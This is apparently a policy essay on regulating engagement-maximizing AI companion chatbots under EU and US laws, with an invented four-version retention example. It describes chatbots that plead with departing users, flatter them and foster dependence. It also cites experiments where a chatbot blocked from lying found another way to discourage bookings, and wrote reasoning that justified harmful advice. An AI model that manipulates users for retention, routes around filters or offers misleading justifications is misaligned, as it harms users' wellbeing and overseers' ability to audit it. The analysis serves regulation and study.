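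The idea of an off switch dates from early in the Commission's preparations. In early 2025, the head of its consumer law unit said that letting users turn off addictive features was "a real possibility", according to an account by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. At that stage, the Commission was also considering default-off settings and a ban on particularly harmful features aimed at children. Much of the plan for children has since moved into the KIDS Act, leaving the off switch as the measure for adults.

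Article 29 should help protect the switch by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company could not hide the switch deep in its menus or quietly reset it, as Facebook and Instagram did with their non-profiled feeds before a Dutch court intervened. For chatbots, the ban would probably also cover a character that begged a user not to turn off its messages.

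It is less certain whether a working switch would protect a company from other claims. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature covered by Article 17 could still be illegal under the general ban on manipulation, and worries that companies will use the switch as a defence. Parliament could settle this by adding one sentence saying that complying with Article 17 does not make a manipulative design lawful.

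Sibony and colleagues object to the drafting. They consider the title a misnomer, because the law would cover unfair practices in ordinary shops as well as online. They would also let the Commission update the whole blacklist, not just the digital part. These points matter less for addictive design, since the Commission could already update both the list of deceptive interfaces and Article 17. That power is especially useful for chatbots, because each new model can bring new tactics.

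The meaning of "addictive" will probably cause more trouble in court. Both proposals use the idea of compulsive or excessive use, but Fernandes and Palumbo observe that the term "addictive design" is new to the operative text of EU legislation, so judges will have no settled meaning to apply. This matters less for an off switch than for a ban. A company that wrongly labels a harmless feature addictive has only added a setting, whereas under Article 9 of the KIDS Act the same mistake would take the feature away from every teenager. Vermont's definition, which requires use to disrupt major activities such as sleep or learning, would give European judges a more concrete test.

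### Fines and the estimated benefit

Breaking any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so authorities would not have to apply the general test each time. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements that affect much of the EU. Currently, national authorities bring consumer cases and the Commission only coordinates them. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, notes that the 6 percent fines belong to a separate enforcement reform proposed alongside the Digital Fairness Act. If that reform failed, the new rules could still become law, but national authorities would have to enforce them. In joint cases, the maximum fine they could impose would have to be at least 4 percent of a company's turnover in the countries concerned, which could be much less than 6 percent of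 its worldwide turnover.

The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer detriment a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. This figure covers all the proposed measures, including those on subscriptions and hidden advertising as well as addictive design. The Commission's 2024 review estimated that online problems cost at least €7.9 billion a year. The new figure is higher probably partly because it includes the value of lost time.

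Counting time makes sense for a law about attention, but small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the total. If 100 million Europeans each regained five minutes a day, and valued an hour at €5, the benefit would be about €15 billion a year, more than the Commission's total estimate. If users have an off switch, the time saved also depends on how many of them find it and keep the feature off.

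## Can a ban on features stop a company from optimizing for engagement?

A law can ban a feature, but the company can still choose other ways to bring people back. This is easier with chatbots than with ordinary apps, because a language model can hold people's attention in more ways than a law can list.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company runs a companion app for adults. It randomly assigns 10,000 new users to each of four versions of its chatbot and counts how many still use it 30 days later.

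| Version | How it behaves | Still using it after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Answers politely and lets people leave | 2,000 (20%) |
| Curious | Like Plain, but asks personal questions | 2,200 (22%) |
| Warm | Like Curious, but affectionate and quick to agree | 2,500 (25%) |
| Pleading | Like Warm, but begs users who say goodbye to stay | 2,600 (26%) |

Without a law, the company would release Pleading. If a law bans pleas at goodbye, the company deletes Pleading and releases Warm instead. Users can then leave without the chatbot pleading with them to stay, which is a real improvement. But Pleading kept 600 more users than Plain, and Warm keeps 500 more, so the company retains five-sixths of the gain. It also still ranks its versions by retention, so its next round of tests may find a lawful version that keeps more users than Pleading did.

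The result depends on the gap between Warm and Pleading. If pleading had been the only tactic that worked, the ban would have eliminated the gain. But pleading is probably not that valuable. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that it delayed people's departure by less than half a minute on average and put many of them off the app.

Companies can easily find lawful replacements for banned features. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, which draws on interviews and chat excerpts from young adults with AI partners, describes a companion that told a student leaving for school to enjoy the day, then added, "tonight, when you're done studying, I want to hear how it all went." Many people would find this message kind, and it doesn't plead with the student to stay, but it gives the student a reason to come back that evening.

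A longer list of banned behaviour would catch more. Washington's list covers excessive praise and prompts to return, though mainly for minors. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, goes further. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards minors. These include encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support and claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship. Much of Warm's behaviour would be risky under that law if its users were children. Personal questions would probably still be lawful, and the company could return to Curious.

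A model can also find a replacement for a blocked behaviour during training, without anyone at the company choosing it. Williams and colleagues trained a booking chatbot that began talking users out of booking when a filter stopped it from lying. Filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in some of their other settings. Their users were simulated, so the experiment shows that substitution can happen, but not how often it does in commercial products.

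### Where feature bans work well

Feature bans work best on features an inspector can see and a company cannot easily replace. Notifications are a good example. App code sends them, so one setting can stop them, and the company has few other ways to reach someone who has closed the app. A law can cover emails and text messages too. Streaks and paid relationship levels are also in the app code, and an inspector can find them by using the app for a week or two.

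Chatbots' pleas for users to stay when they say goodbye are easy to test for, even though the model generates them. In an audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, two people independently judged which replies were manipulative. Their agreement was at least 0.91 for every app, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An inspector who sends 200 goodbyes has a 98 percent chance of catching a chatbot that pleads in only 2 percent of its replies to them. To catch one that pleads only with certain people, the inspector should invent some users who seem lonely or easily led.

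A rule on goodbyes also protects heavy users more than the averages suggest. Most of the conversations De Freitas and colleagues examined contained no goodbye, but more than half of the longest ones included one.

Online dating provides a precedent. Some dating apps sent people teasers such as "someone likes you" to bring them back or sell them a subscription. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a permanent FTC order against one company that did this, Match Group. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures. An investigator can check whether the admirer in such a message was real.

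A ban on addictive features has to define them narrowly, though. Another California law from September 2026, AB 1709, requires social media companies to stop offering "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. According to Lecher, the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a full ban on social media for users under 16.

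### The same app under rules on objectives and effects

The table applies each kind of rule to the invented app.

| Rule | What a regulator must prove | Records needed | How the company could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature: no pleas at goodbye | The chatbot pleads | Replies to test goodbyes | Invite users back before they say goodbye |
| Objective: no choosing or training a chatbot to increase use | Expected use influenced the choice or the training | A/B test logs for every version, reward signals and their weights, launch criteria | Rank versions by a rating that tracks retention |
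| Effect: no chatbot likely to cause emotional dependence | Warm makes more people dependent than Plain does, or is likely to | Lists of who got which version, and a follow-up of all of them | Run a short or small study that finds nothing |

Under the rule on the objective, the company commits a breach by releasing Warm because it chose the chatbot for its retention, whatever Warm says in any particular chat. A rival that released an identical chatbot because its testers found it kind would not breach the rule. The rule discourages the kind of decision that produced Warm and would produce its successor, though it seems odd to treat the two companies differently when their users have the same experience.

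The company could most easily get around the rule by changing what it measures. It could rank versions by user ratings, knowing that highly rated versions also bring people back. Meta's researchers chose to reward heart reactions partly because they were linked to people coming back. A regulator would therefore need to ask how well the new measure predicts retention and whether the company knew that it did. An anti-circumvention clause, like the one in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, would help.

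A June draft of California's Adam's Law defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The draft restricted such validation when it was likely to substantially impair a child's autonomy. The final law drops that definition and covers praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". A regulator can judge this from the chat, without the company's test logs. But mild, constant agreement that a company has tuned for retention may never look disproportionate.

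*Love for Believable AI* (2026), a paper on characters that favour a particular user, proposes a strict rule for what designers may optimize. How much a character favours a user must never depend on payment, the value of retaining that user, or any goal of maximizing engagement. Auditors must be able to inspect the inputs used to calculate the favour. The paper reports no data from users, so nobody knows yet how such a character would compare with an ordinary companion.

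To enforce a rule on the effect, a regulator could use the company's own A/B test, which assigned people to Warm or Plain at random, but would also need to measure dependence. Suppose a survey three months later finds 400 dependent people among the 10,000 who got Plain and 600 among the 10,000 who got Warm. That would mean Warm made about 200 more people dependent than Plain would have.

The survey has to include people who have stopped using the app. Warm may have kept lonely people who would have left Plain, so comparing only current users couldn't separate the chatbot's effect on people from differences in who stays. At these rates, the company would also need answers from about 1,900 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A study of 200 people would probably find no significant difference, and the company could present that result as proof of safety.

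The rule on the effect also works slowly, because the additional 200 people are already dependent by the time the survey is finished. A law that covers "likely" effects would let a regulator use the survey results against the company's next, similar version.

### Audits, tests and follow-up

Audits of training and selection criteria would supply the evidence for a rule on the objective, but the audits legislators have adopted so far mostly cover other things. A July 2025 draft of SB 243, California's first companion-chatbot law, required regular independent third-party audits and a public summary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted version did not. Adam's Law brings audits back, but auditors will check whether companies comply with its child-safety duties, and neither its definitions nor its list of forbidden behaviour includes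 a test of what a company rewards in training.

Outsiders will also see little of the results. The audit reports are confidential, and the state's attorney general can obtain one only for cause but must publish an annual report on the audits starting in 2028. A clause in a parallel bill would have let the attorney general share audit reports with child-safety groups. The state's chamber of commerce welcomed its removal (CalChamber, 2026). Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also prevents anyone outside government from judging how rigorous an audit was.

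Self-assessment has a poor record. Very large platforms have completed three rounds of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, and Albert and colleagues find that these rarely dealt meaningfully with engagement-based design. The platforms tended to blame "bad actors" who post content that is illegal or breaks platform rules. Belli sees the same weakness in the AI Act and California's AI safety law, SB 53, which mainly let the company run the tests, choose the method and define the harm.

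Belli prefers an approach like EU food law, which defines what is safe and has national authorities take their own samples. That would work well for chatbots' pleas for users to stay when they say goodbye. It would work less well for dependence, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how dependent a chatbot will make people, as a laboratory can count the bacteria in cheese.

Williams and colleagues found that standard tests before release can also miss harmful behavior. When they added ordinary safety data to the training, their therapy chatbot scored better on these tests, but its harmful advice barely changed. Having another language model judge the chatbot's replies worked better, at least when the harm was obvious. But this check has to use the kinds of conversation the chatbot trained on, which normally only the company has. A regulator could require companies to run the check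 themselves and show an auditor both the conversations and the results.

An auditor could not rely on the chatbot's explanations of its replies either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Adam's Law makes pre-release testing more demanding. Companies must assess the risks of each new or substantially changed companion chatbot, describe their tests, and explain why if they use only public benchmarks. But they only have to consider psychological harm that is severe and reasonably foreseeable, so a company could meet that standard without checking whether teenagers who use its chatbot see their friends less.

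Following real users would fill that gap. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes that regulators make major companies publish independent audits of whether heavy use of chatbots for emotional support is associated with loneliness and less human contact. It argues that regulation should address the cumulative effects of routine use as well as separate incidents. The aim is sensible, but a correlation would not show whether heavy use causes these problems or results from them. Companies could find out by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of consenting adults on a version like Plain. Kirk and colleagues have shown that a month-long randomized trial is feasible, though no company appears to have published one on a companion it had tuned for retention.

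### Defaults, loyalty and liability

Defaults are the tool with the most evidence behind them. The Netflix experiment suggests that people often leave a default alone even when they dislike it, and the limit-setting experiment showed that firm time limits reduce use. From July 2027, Adam's Law will turn off push notifications and memory of earlier chats for minors and limit their use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent will be able to change these settings.

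A time limit would not change the ranking in the worked example, because someone who opens the app for ten minutes on the thirtieth day still counts as retained. It would limit how much of the evening a user can spend with a chatbot instead of other people, which is probably the greater danger. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) opposes mandatory time limits and prefers parental controls. Adam's Law lets parents adjust every default, so the practical difference is for children whose parents do nothing.

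A duty of loyalty requires a company to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as a lawyer must with a client. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), as introduced in January, would impose one on the operator of any chatbot that has at least a million monthly users and that minors are reasonably likely to use. The operator would have to look for signs that a user is becoming emotionally dependent and take reasonable steps to reduce that dependence. It could not add features "designed to make the chatbot privilege the interests of the operator" over those of a minor.

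That clause could apply to Warm if the app had young users and its test logs showed that the company chose an agreeable chatbot for its own benefit. But the word "designed" lets a company argue that nobody planned the behaviour. Parts of Washington's list allow the same defence. Looking for dependence also requires analysing people's most intimate conversations.

*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) makes a philosophical case for such duties. The provider knows that memory, warmth and attentive replies will make people rely on the product, and it benefits when they do, so its obligations come from the design, regardless of the AI's moral status. This is a good reason to expect something of the company, but it doesn't settle how much. Lawmakers also have little experience with such duties to go on. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative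 AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists a duty-of-loyalty bill in North Carolina that has not advanced since its introduction in 2025.

Legislators have used liability more often. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) finds that most of the state chatbot bills it reviewed rely on attorneys general and civil penalties. A significant minority let individuals sue, and a few make companies liable for specific harms to minors and don't allow contracts to waive that liability. Lawsuits have led to settlements, as in the Garcia case, but the law is still unsettled on whether a chatbot's tendency to foster dependence is a defect.

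Liability works well for severe harm with a clear history, such as months of messages before a suicide attempt, but poorly for gradual dependence. In the worked example, 600 people became dependent on Warm, but about 400 of them would have become dependent on Plain too. Someone who sues usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, and the chance that Warm made the difference for any one of the 600 is only about one in three. All 600 could therefore lose, even though Warm caused about 200 of them to become dependent. A regulator avoids this problem if it can act on results for the whole group.

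### Objections to regulating attachment

Engagement often reflects usefulness. People may return to Warm because it is better company than Plain, and fixing a bug also raises retention. This is a convincing objection to forbidding companies to look at retention at all, but a less convincing defence of choosing by retention alone, because the number is the same whether people are glad to return or wish they could stop. The company could let people try Plain and Warm for a week each and then ask which they want for the next month. If most of them chose Warm, that would be a good reason to release it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests requiring companies to prioritize measures of well-being alongside engagement.

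Attachment may also help lonely adults. One man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* pays $40 for a companion that claims to be autistic, as he is, and to have had the same family trouble. He says it helps his mental health. Another companion comforted a woman who felt lonely while travelling by recommending a restaurant and pretending to have eaten there on a business trip.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests how to keep this benefit. It separates features that give people care from those that make them feel they must care for the AI. Companies could keep a companion's constant availability, validation and empathy, but remove its displays of need and its obstacles to leaving. The woman who got the restaurant tip might welcome that, since her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, no matter how often she swore she did. But the change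 would leave most of Warm intact, and validation can itself do harm, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy showed.

Critics also call "dependence" too vague to enforce, and Ambrose objects to "nebulous definitions" of harm in chatbot bills generally. The Virginia bill describes emotional dependence more concretely. Its signs include a user saying the chatbot is their main source of emotional support, being distressed at the prospect of losing it, or using it in place of human relationships. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) adds increasingly frequent use and less contact with people.

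These signs would still be wrong about some individuals. A housebound widower might call a chatbot his main source of support because he has no other, and taking it away would not help him. The definition works much better for comparing versions of a chatbot. If a survey wrongly counts some contented people as dependent, it should do so about equally often in two randomly chosen groups using different versions, so the difference between the groups will still show which version does more harm.

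Often no single message is harmful. One woman told her AI companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people instead. It encouraged her to go, then added, "But until then, you always have me." A friend might say the same. Years after she had stopped using the app, she logged in for the study and the companion told her that it had missed her. The law already deals with patterns like this in other areas. Fifty phone calls from a former partner in one night may be harassment, even though a single call is legal. A regulator needs whole conversation histories, which users would have to donate. That takes time, but 13 of the 16 people in the study agreed to share parts of theirs.

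Regulators could also examine the training that produces the pattern. Roeingh points out that Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act covers a chatbot's features and behaviour but does not expressly address training. An inspector might therefore spend months inferring from chats what the company rewarded in training, when a list of reward signals would show it in an afternoon.

The last objection is that limits on warmth restrict speech and adults' choices. Broad definitions make this worse. IAPP warns that a business could fall under the rules on companions just by making its customer chatbot friendly to build brand loyalty. Lists of forbidden replies could also be challenged in American courts because they restrict speech based on its content.

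A rule on what companies optimize for avoids some of this because it doesn't forbid a chatbot from saying any particular thing. An adult who wanted a flirtatious companion could ask for one and get it, but the company could not make every companion more flirtatious because flirting raised retention. Companies would probably argue that deciding how a chatbot talks is a form of expression. Judge Davila rejected a similar argument about feeds that merely mirror what users seem to want, but courts have not settled the question for feeds or chatbots.
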